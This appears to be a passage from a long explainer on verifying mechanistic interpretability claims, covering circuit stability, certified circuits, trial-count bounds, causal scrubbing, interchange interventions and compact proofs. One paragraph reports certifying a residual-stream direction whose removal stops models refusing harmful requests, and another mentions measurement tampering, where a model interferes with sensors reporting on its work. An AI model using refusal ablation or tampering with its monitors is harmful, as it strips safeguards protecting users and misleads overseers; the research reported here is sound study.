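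In the same experiment, for IOI and greater-than, replacing the entire model's values with values from corrupted prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when the values were replaced with zeros. One possible reason is that replacing everything gives the model's answer to the corrupted prompt, which is roughly neutral, whereas replacing only the circuit leaves behind components that push towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

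### Would other data give the same circuit?

These tests take the circuit as given. Builders now often find circuits with a program that scores every edge on a sample of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges, so a different sample may produce a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue that researchers should treat circuit discovery like any other estimate from limited data.

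The quantity to be estimated is an edge's average effect over the whole domain:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\big[\,S(e, x, x')\,\big]$$

Here $S(e, x, x')$ is the change in the model's score on prompt $x$ when edge $e$ takes its value from the corrupted prompt $x'$. A builder averages $S$ over some prompts and applies a cut-off. Edges near the cut-off can fall on either side by chance, so a small error in the scores can change the circuit a lot.

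In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Computing exact effects is slow, so most programs estimate them from gradients. With edge attribution patching, a popular estimator, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset (samples of the original size, drawn with replacement) and ran circuit discovery on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two 100-edge circuits would share about 72 edges. The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). Bootstrap samples repeat some prompts and omit about 37% of them, so they are in effect smaller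 datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

Changing the program's settings also changed the circuit. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings of one method gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with only three edges in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model at similar rates, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Few of their own circuits would qualify, but many of those circuits were poor to begin with. On IOI in the same Llama model, every setting gave a circuit that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect bad circuits to agree with one another. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, by contrast, discovery on three different datasets gave overlaps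 of 0.8 to 1.0 in four models of up to 4 billion parameters. Three runs are a much weaker check than 100, but they suggest that instability is not inevitable. (More data may not always settle the matter, since several different circuits can pass the same test.)

### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this kind of resampling into a guarantee. Their procedure works with any discovery program:

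1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and run the discovery program on what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times. Each run is a vote on every component, for or against including it in the circuit.
3. Certify a component as in the circuit if its true share of votes is above a threshold $\tau$, and as out if the share against it is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, and leave the component out.

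The true share would take infinitely many runs to measure, so step 3 uses a confidence bound. The guarantee then holds with 99.9% confidence for changes to up to $r$ examples, where a change is an insertion, a deletion or a substitution:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. In each run, step 1 deletes all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, which leaves the same examples that would have remained before the change. So the change can lower a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A component whose share started above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge \tfrac12$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

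With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the fraction is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.9 \approx 5.67$, so $r = 5$. As a check, five changes can lower the share by at most $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$, from 0.95 to 0.54. A sixth could lower it to 0.48.

But 0.54 is only a majority, below the 0.95 threshold. Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that certified decisions are guaranteed to stay the same, but the proof in their appendix shows only that the majority vote does not flip. If a checker changed five examples and re-ran the whole procedure, it might therefore now abstain on some components and produce a smaller circuit.

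On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the edges, whereas the underlying discovery method needed 30%. On greater-than, the certified circuit needed 1% instead of 4%. The radius was 9 changes for IOI and 50 for greater-than, out of 100 prompts.

The radius of 50 is somewhat doubtful because it relies on deleting 99% of the prompts. That leaves an average of one prompt per run, and if prompts are deleted independently, 37% of runs should have none. A component can reach the 90% vote threshold only if the program also picks it in most of those empty runs. The IOI radius is less doubtful, since about five prompts remain in an average run.

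Anani and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 100 object classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier. The certification covered changes to at most one image out of 50. Certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy with 34% of the model's components, while circuits found by ordinary discovery averaged 83% with 70%. On photographs selected because they fool classifiers, certified circuits scored 94%, ordinary circuits 60% and the full model 7%.

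That 94% measures accuracy, not faithfulness. Anani and colleagues evaluated each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%, while one that behaved like the model would score 7%. The accuracy gains also nearly vanished on a vision transformer, where certified and ordinary circuits peaked within about two points of each other.

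The procedure certifies that a circuit is stable, but a stable circuit can still be wrong. A discovery program that ignored the data and always returned the same ten heads would win every vote, and its circuit would get the largest radius the settings allow. The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset, whereas a guarantee over a continuous region of inputs needs a solver. Stability is still worth certifying, and doing so here takes little time. By storing and reusing each image's scores, Anani and colleagues ran all 1,000 votes for one ResNet-101 circuit in 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 seconds for a single ordinary run.

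### How many measurements a claim needs

A checker who wants to confirm a score needs to know how many prompts to run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple answer for any score between 0 and 1. To measure its average to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to run

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent tests. An accuracy of 5 points either way at 95% confidence takes 738 tests, and an accuracy of 1 point takes about 18,400.

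The formula assumes that the checker chooses $n$ beforehand. In practice, people look at the results after 100 tests, then after 500, and stop when they like them. Each look adds another chance of mistaking luck for a finding. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability $1-\delta$, so the checker may stop at any time. The simplest version spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points, which by my arithmetic raises the number of tests from 738 to about 4,200. A version that adapts to how variable the scores are reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. The checker may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, but must then reweight each result to correct for the uneven sampling.

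Estimating a score precisely is often more than a claim requires. If the claim is "above 90%" and the truth is 99%, a rough measurement will do. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out the least that a given claim can cost. Consider every mechanism that would make the claim false, and find the one whose experimental results would be hardest to tell apart from those of the real network. The information distance $D^*$ is the average evidence that one trial provides against that mechanism:

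$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the real mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms under which the claim would be false, $a$ is a type of experiment, $w_a$ is the share of trials that use it, and $P^a$ is the distribution of its results. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how fast data from one distribution rule out another. If a test accepts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$ and is certain to accept this true claim eventually, it needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average.

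When $D^* = 0$, no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs at a chosen delay follow the same distribution for every input, so experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials.

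For circuits, He and colleagues tested claims of the form "some set of at most $k$ heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time". They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced the chosen heads' outputs with those from a second prompt, in which the other name is repeated. A trial succeeds if the model switches to the second prompt's answer. Each trial either succeeds or fails, like a coin toss, so $D^*$ compares a coin with the set's true success rate to one that succeeds 90% of the time.

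In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time. This is so close to 90% that $D^*$ is only about 0.00014, and testing the claim at $\alpha = 0.05$ takes at least about 20,000 trials. The test by He and colleagues took a median of 93,916. In another model with the same architecture but a different random start, two heads succeeded 97.5% of the time. The minimum for that model is about 70 trials, and the test took 391. Both models were more than 99% accurate on the task, so a checker could not have predicted the difference in the number of trials from their behavior.

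When a result is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them quadruples the number of trials needed, so builders have a reason not to register the highest threshold they think they can defend. If the threshold for GPT-2 small had been 85% instead of 90%, the minimum would have fallen from roughly 20,000 trials to about 220.

The usual shortcut is to estimate the success rate of every candidate set of heads on one batch of prompts and check whether any exceeds the threshold. With hundreds of candidates, some will exceed it by luck. When the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this shortcut accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The test from He et al. accepted no such claim in 3,600 attempts. Their test also remains valid however the builder found the circuit, because it counts only trials run after the builder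 has proposed that set of heads.

He and colleagues then tested 223 claims about seven instruction-tuned models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered each claim beforehand, with a prediction of how much testing it would need. All but three passed, after between 32 and about 45,000 trials. The pass rate is unsurprising, since they had picked claims that a pilot study suggested were true. It is more impressive that the amount of testing fell within the predicted range 89% of the time, because a checker can then estimate the work before agreeing to run a test.

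They applied the same method to refusals of harmful requests. In the five models that refused most such requests, 120 to 200 trials were enough to certify that removing one particular direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing in more than 90% of cases. With the certified direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before.

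Checking that a circuit is as small as possible takes far more trials than checking that it is sufficient. One working set of three heads shows that three are enough, but showing that two are not requires ruling out every pair. For recalling capital cities in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, certifying that three heads suffice took 100 trials, while certifying that no single head or pair does took about 115,000.

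## Causal scrubbing: testing what each part is said to represent

An ablation test can show that three heads are enough to recall a capital city, but not what each head does. A builder could pick the right heads, describe all their jobs wrongly, and still pass. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to test the descriptions as well. If a part of the model represents only one fact about the input, its outputs on any two inputs that share that fact should be interchangeable. The checker therefore swaps such outputs throughout the model in a single run and measures how much worse the model performs.

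### A hypothesis in three parts

The builder has to write the explanation as a triple $(G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is the model's computational graph. The builder may redraw it, as long as it still gives the same output on every input.
- $I$, the interpretation, is a much smaller graph. Its nodes compute things that a person can name, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
- $c$ maps each node of $I$ to its own node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an edge, $G$ must have the corresponding edge. Any node of $G$ that $c$ leaves out is irrelevant to the behaviour, according to the hypothesis.

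Redrawing $G$ lets the builder make quite precise claims. For example, the builder can rewrite an MLP layer's output $m(x)$ as $g(x) + (m(x) - g(x))$ for any function $g$, and then claim that $g(x)$ matters and the remainder is noise. But redrawing also allows useless explanations, such as a single node containing a lookup table of all the model's answers. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso et al.), a longer draft of the same work, calls redrawing one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

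Palumbo and colleagues require translators between the model's numbers and the explanation's symbols. Here $c$ records only which nodes correspond, so the builder doesn't need to know how a head encodes a fact. But this makes the test weaker, because it checks only whether a node of $G$ and its partner in $I$ sort the inputs into the same groups. It can't distinguish a node that encodes "greater than 3" from one that encodes "not greater than 3".

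### One run, step by step

Redwood Research illustrates the algorithm with a small model that takes three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and node D combines their outputs. According to the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of the two is. The hypothesis treats C and the third number as irrelevant.

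The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's output on one input should be able to replace its output on the other. B's outputs are not interchangeable, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. D's outputs are interchangeable, because the OR is true for both inputs.

The algorithm makes every kind of swap that the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output. A run might go like this (all the inputs after the first two are made up):

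1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7), with the label "true".
2. D should represent the OR, which is true for the reference. Draw a random input for which it is also true, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 and the second is not. To supply A, draw any input whose first number is greater than 3, say (4, 1, 9). To supply B, draw any input whose second number is not, say (7, 2, 5).
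4. C should not matter, so compute it on a completely random input, say (1, 9, 2).
5. A should depend only on the first number. Keep the 4 but take the other two numbers from another random input, so that A receives, say, (4, 8, 6). In the same way, B keeps the 2 and receives, say, (9, 2, 1).
6. Run D on these outputs of A, B and C, and compare the result with the label from step 1.

The model now computes its answer from pieces of five different inputs, and only the reference input's label remains. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "true". B's number was greater than 3 and now isn't, which the hypothesis allows because it claims that only the OR affects the output, a claim that ablating C alone would not test.

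The checker repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results. Let $f(x)$ measure the behaviour on input $x$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the dataset. An accurate hypothesis $h$ should give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[f(x)]$$

Chan and colleagues describe the mixture of inputs as the most random (maximum-entropy) one in which every node of $I$ still receives each combination of values as often as it does on real data.

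When several irrelevant nodes feed into the same node, they could share one random input or each have their own. Redwood Research makes them share, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the builder drew an attention layer as one node or twelve. This convention can change the score, so it belongs in the claim along with the ablation rule.

### Why resample

The right replacement value depends on what "this part doesn't matter" means. Redwood Research proposes that it means the model may depend on the usual distribution of the part's outputs, but not on which output occurs on a particular input. Resampling tests this directly because it preserves the distribution and breaks the link to the input. If the claim meant that the model never uses the part's output at all, the checker could replace the output with enormous numbers. That would wreck almost any real model, so builders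 can't mean this.

Replacing a part's output with zeros or its mean tests a slightly different model. Suppose developers train a model with dropout, which sets the outputs of random parts to zero. The model normally relies on parts $M_1$ and $M_2$, but has learned to fall back on $M_3$ whenever $M_2$ outputs zero. A checker who zeroes $M_2$ triggers the fallback, sees almost no drop in performance, and wrongly concludes that $M_2$ is irrelevant. Replacing $M_2$'s output with its output on a different input doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops.

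### The share of loss recovered

The usual behaviour to explain is that a model has a low loss, which is the penalty for bad predictions that training reduces. The score for a hypothesis is then the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after all the swaps. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the model's loss when the checker shuffles the labels, so that each answer is scored against another input's label. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. Scores can be above 100% or below zero, and Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

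The score compares average losses, and two very different functions can have the same average loss. If a model computes $\sin x$, the scrubbed version computes $\cos x$, and the right answer is always 0, both have the same mean squared error over a full cycle. The hypothesis then recovers 100% of the loss even though the two outputs disagree almost everywhere. Chan and colleagues chose averages because a hypothesis that had to match every output would also have to explain the model's noise.

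### A parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first tried the method on a tiny transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. In a balanced string there are as many "(" as ")", and no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The team already had an explanation from earlier work, which it split into three claims:

1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with "(". Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never goes negative.
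2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 read only the first position, where head 0.0 has written the proportion of open parentheses.
3. Head 2.1 reads every position, and what it reads there is whether the depth is negative at that point.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis gets more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. In the final version, one run combined pieces of up to 51 inputs.

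These percentages are less impressive when converted back into losses. The intact model's loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss was 4.30, so a score of 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.2. The shuffled loss is so high because the model is nearly always confident, and a confident wrong answer adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. But 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of only 0.57, which is a score of 87% on the table's scale.

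So the full explanation did worse than a constant guess, as the team acknowledged in a comment. They argued that the scrubbed model is still very confident, and that just rescaling its confidence should bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. This is plausible, but they had not measured it. A checker should ask for the score of a constant guess alongside any figure for loss recovered.

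### Induction heads on ordinary text

The other test case was a two-layer language model without MLP layers, like the ones in which Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads. Redwood Research used web text in which induction was likely to help. The first hypothesis was roughly the textbook account. If "blue" followed "cat" earlier in the text, then when "cat" appears again, the induction head's query depends only on the token "cat". The key at "blue" depends only on what the first layer copied from the previous position, and the value at "blue" depends only on the token "blue".

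This recovered 35% of the loss. Three changes raised it to 86%:

- The head may match on three consecutive tokens instead of one.
- Queries and values may also depend on what the first layer computes from the token at their own position.
- Three first-layer heads attend to repeated copies of the current token. The hypothesis treats these heads as if each position attended only to itself, and counts the difference as noise.

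The first two changes let more information through, so some rise was to be expected. The low starting point is more interesting because it shows that Elhage and colleagues' account leaves out most of what the heads contribute on ordinary text, at least by this measure. They had tested the account on repeated random tokens, where little except exact matching can help. Even the 86% is for a rather loose claim, since *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the final hypotheses as neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a human.

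### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because both allow the same swaps. Features that usually occur together are nearly as hard to separate. In an earlier version of the first claim about the parenthesis checker, heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only that the counts were equal. That version recovered 88%, and someone checking the claim couldn't have told from that score that half of the description was missing. Adding the missing half, a check for an initial "(", raised the score to 93%.

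A property can also be too rare to test. Redwood Research gives the example of a text in which a certain first name appears at three exact positions and a certain last name at three others. Probably only one text in the dataset fits. The algorithm then has to swap that text for itself, which changes nothing, so this part of the hypothesis passes untested. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem, because the algorithm swaps only exact matches and two inputs may never match exactly.

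A builder can exploit this by claiming that every node matters and represents everything about the input. That hypothesis allows no swaps, so it always passes, as Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) point out in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. A high score therefore means little until the checker knows how much the hypothesis allowed the algorithm to scramble.

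Leaving out harmful parts, such as the IOI heads that push against the right name, raises the score here as it does in ablation tests, because scrubbing scrambles their output. The gain can hide the loss from a helpful part that the builder also missed. Harmful parts also appear outside the IOI circuit. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied why language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters make mistakes with parentheses. Many components made separate predictions, some reliable and some not, and errors occurred when the unreliable ones dominated. A builder who described only the reliable components could easily get a misleadingly high score.

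Scrambling can also reduce noise. Suppose two parts add the same random error, with variance 1, to the residual stream. Their combined error has variance 4. If the algorithm takes their outputs from two different inputs, the errors are independent and the combined variance is only 2, so the scrubbed model may beat the real one. This happened with the parenthesis checker. An early version of the third claim recovered 77% when everything head 2.1 read at a position came from the same input. The team then made the claim stricter by specifying which terms mattered and drawing each from a different input. The score should have dropped but rose to 84%, and the team did not accept the improvement as real.

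Some false hypotheses do far better than the model itself. Imagine a game in which the player sees a number and must give the last bit of its hash, which is in effect a coin toss for anyone who can't compute it. Half of the rounds are easy and half are hard:

| Round | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | +10 | −20 | 0 |

A model that can't compute hashes should guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points per round. Suppose the builder claims that the model's output represents its guess in easy rounds and the *correct* bit in hard rounds. Under this hypothesis, in a hard round where the correct bit is 1, the algorithm may use the output from any round where the represented value is 1. About half of these are other hard rounds, where the model says "I don't know". The rest are easy rounds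 in which it guessed 1. So the scrubbed model answers correctly half the time and is never wrong, which earns 5 points on average.

The score on easy rounds falls from 0.5 points to 0.25, but the overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. The interpretation contains the right answers, and the algorithm uses it to choose the replacements, so the answers leak into the run. Causal scrubbing is therefore not a sound check, even with unlimited data.

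Causal scrubbing can also be slow, because the algorithm follows every path through the interpretation separately and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the interpretation's size. An interpretation with 20 stages of two nodes each, where every node feeds both nodes of the next stage, has only 40 nodes but about a million paths. Jenner and colleagues suggest following a small random share of the paths, though they don't know whether the test would stay as strict.

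### Adding an adversary

Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary amend the hypothesis to change its score as much as possible. The adversary may only make the hypothesis more specific, by pointing out something else that matters. If the builder has already mentioned everything relevant, no amendment should change the score much.

This would deal with several of the failures above. The adversary can insist that all the terms at a position come from the same input, which brings the parenthesis checker's 84% back to 77%. In the guessing game, the adversary only needs to point out that the model says "I don't know" in hard rounds. The algorithm then can't swap outputs between hard and easy rounds, and the average returns to 0.25. The adversary can't help with features that always occur together, because adding one to a hypothesis that already includes the other doesn't rule out any swaps.

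The proposal also has no guaranteed way to combine the builder's hypothesis with the adversary's amendment. The two have to fit on the same graph, and if each side has redrawn $G$ differently, merging them may be impossible. The Alignment Research Center, whose work on heuristic arguments (arguments that later evidence can overturn) influenced the method, had worked on essentially this problem without solving it.

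Causal scrubbing by itself is a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat. Once an adversary is added, a pass shows only that one particular opponent found nothing wrong with the explanation, and that opponent may not have looked hard. The team would have preferred something closer to a proof checker, but suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation of a network.

### What the percentage is worth

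A few months after publication, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote in the comments that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. A middling score could mean that an explanation was basically wrong, or that it was mostly right but missing some minor factors. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. The actual scores were low enough that he considered the explanations partly correct, and he didn't know how useful a partly correct explanation is.

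Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by how well they help with downstream tasks that people care about, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or distinguishing cases in which the model reaches the same answer by different mechanisms. Builders could still use loss recovered to search for explanations. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by whether they write well.

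In a later review, Shlegeris still thought loss recovered was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains, "by a pretty large margin". But he saw the paper's main contribution as its negative results. The textbook account of induction heads had done badly, the team's results on the IOI circuit were mediocre, and Redwood Research gave up interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size, so he considered measures of faithfulness unimportant. He recommended that researchers who work with model internals focus directly on tasks such as detecting measurement tampering, where a model interferes with the sensors that report on its work instead of doing the work. He also thought others had avoided causal scrubbing partly because it is a nuisance to implement and makes their explanations look bad.

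Some people in the thread disagreed. One commenter pointed out that researchers had used causal scrubbing on many toy models with decent success. This commenter had applied it to the published explanation of a network that does modular addition, and found the explanation held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of public interpretability puzzles. Another commenter worried that the method sets the bar too high for what counts as a real circuit. Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism extended to circuits with no description of what their parts do, as long as they helped with some task. The answer was that Shlegeris had probably meant explanations that a human can fully understand.

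Downstream tasks are attractive to an independent checker because the results can be confirmed without reading the explanation or trusting the builder. If a builder uses an explanation to find an input that fools the model, the checker can confirm this by running the model once. The result is also clear, since the model either gives the wrong answer or doesn't, while loss recovered has no natural pass mark. But the input shows only that the model has this weakness. A builder could have found it by trial and error, or with the help of an explanation that is wrong in every other respect. Downstream tasks can therefore replace faithfulness scores for someone who wants a particular result from interpretability, but not for someone who needs to know whether the explanation is true.

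### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the interpretation's values unchanged. A reader of the 2022 post asked whether it could also make swaps that should change the model's behaviour, and check that they do. A co-author thought this might be a good idea, but worried that such swaps could push the model into states it never normally reaches, so that a correct hypothesis might fail the test.

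Researchers working on causal abstraction ran tests of this kind before causal scrubbing appeared. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, and describes how to test whether the same intervention has the same effect in each. Its main tool is the interchange intervention. The checker runs the network on a base input, but sets some of its neurons to the values they have when the network runs on a source input. The checker then does the same to the matching variable in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

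Their example task takes four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second does, and then whether those two results are equal. In the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, the second pair does match. If the checker takes the neurons that supposedly represent whether the second pair matches and copies their values from the source run into the base run, the network's answer should change to "true".

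Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_i\big[\text{output of network under } i = \text{output of algorithm under } \omega(i)\big]$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, and so 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm, and published code that confirms the two agree on every intervention, which amounts to a proof on a domain this small.

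| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | only those that should change nothing in the interpretation | also those that should change the answer |
| Comparison | average performance before and after | each output with the algorithm's output |
| A node that feeds two others | can send them values from different inputs | sends both the same value |
| Cost of one run | can be exponential in the size of the interpretation | linear |

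Neither test is stricter overall. Interchange interventions reject the empty hypothesis that every node represents the whole input, which causal scrubbing accepts, and they don't let errors on different inputs cancel out. But causal scrubbing can mix more inputs in a single run, so it may catch errors that interchange interventions miss. Jenner and colleagues also point out that both tests check only the final output, so both accept an interpretation with invented mechanisms as long as those mechanisms never affect the output. If a model's output is constant, almost any interpretation of its internals would pass.

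In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026), Lu, Schmidt and Zhao applied interchange interventions to a two-layer transformer they had trained to add 1 to a binary number. Formal language theory gives a program for this with three operations: fetch the old bit, compute whether a 1 is carried into that place (it is if all the lower bits are 1), and flip the bit if so. For example, adding 1 to 1011 flips the last three bits and gives 1100.

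Nobody knew in advance where the network stored these values, or whether it computed them at all. For each operation, Lu and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a small set of directions in the network's activations that behaved like the corresponding variable when swapped between inputs. On held-out pairs of inputs, accuracy was 0.98 for fetching the bit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the output, compared with 0.5 for chance. Accuracy stayed near chance while the network was memorising its training examples, and jumped above 0.95 when it began to generalise.

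A flexible enough search might find directions to fit any specification, so Lu and colleagues also ran theirs with deliberately wrong specifications, which scored at chance. The task is tiny, and the builder knew the correct algorithm from the start, which is rarely true of language models. But the method suits independent checking, because the builder does the compute-intensive search once and hands over the directions. The checker only has to swap them between fresh pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer.

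## Proving a performance bound from an explanation

A compact proof covers the whole domain, while a check on fresh inputs covers only a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer does its task, then used that explanation to compute a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs. They used the explanation only to decide which calculations the proof could skip.

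### The theorem and its two parts

Let $M$ be the model, $\mathcal{D}$ a distribution over inputs $t$ with correct answers $l$, and $f$ a score for each answer. The theorem says that the expected score is at least $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b$$

In all the experiments here, $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every input is equally likely, so the expected score is the accuracy.

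The proof has two parts. $C$ is a program that takes the model's weights and returns $b$. $Q$ is a mathematical argument that $C$ never overstates the performance of *any* model $M'$ with the same architecture:

$$\forall M':\quad C(M') \le \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M'(t))\big]$$

In the 2025 podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that $C$ is an ordinary function in PyTorch, a common neural network library, while $Q$ is an argument on paper. One could write both in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof.

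Because $Q$ covers every model, the bound can be checked without assuming that the explanation is correct. Suppose a builder thinks that a model attends to large numbers and designs $C$ accordingly, but the model actually attends to small ones. $C$ will then return a bound that is true but too low to be useful. Causal scrubbing lacks this protection, because a false hypothesis can score higher than the model itself.

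A complete proof consists of $Q$ and a record of every step in running $C$ on the weights. The builder writes $Q$ once, and any reasonable $Q$ is much shorter than even the list of the model's weights. Gross and colleagues therefore measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run $C$. This number reflects the work of checking the proof and excludes the builder's work in finding it.

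Two extreme proofs need no explanation. A program that always returns 0 is sound and takes almost no computation, but its bound is vacuous. A program that runs the model on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. An intermediate proof runs the model on half of the inputs and counts the rest as wrong, which certifies 50% accuracy if the model gets all of that half right. Without an explanation, the certified accuracy therefore grows only in proportion to the computation. An explanation is useful if it gives a better bound for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues measure the tightness of a bound $b$ as $b$ divided by the true accuracy.

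$C$ saves computation only by not computing some things exactly. Where an ordinary ablation test would insert a zero, mean or resampled value, $C$ must use whichever allowed value hurts performance most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Leaving out a harmful component can't raise the score under this rule, and errors on different inputs can't cancel. But the worst values for different parts may never occur together in the real model, so the bound can be far below the true accuracy.

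### A model that finds the largest number

The task is to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence length at which they could run the model on every input for comparison.

151 transformers were trained from different random starts, each on 384,000 sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences. Each model has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP layer and residual vectors of 32 numbers. The models' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

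A model this simple reduces to five tables, which one can compute from the weights before seeing any input. The prediction comes from the last position, so the last number in the sequence, $t_{\text{query}}$, determines the head's query. The logits are

$$\sum_i A_i\,\big(\text{EVOU}[t_i] + \text{PVOU}[i]\big) + \text{EU}[t_{\text{query}}]$$

where the attention weights $A_i$ are the softmax of

$$\big(\text{EQKE}[t_{\text{query}}, t_i] + \text{EQKP}[t_{\text{query}}, i]\big)/\sqrt{32}$$

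The letters in each table's name stand for the matrices used to compute it: E for the token embedding, P for positions, U for the unembedding, and Q, K, V and O for the parts of the head. EQKE holds the attention from each query token to each other token. EVOU holds what attending to a token adds to each logit. EU is the direct path, which is the last token's effect on the output without the head. EQKP and PVOU hold the effects of position.

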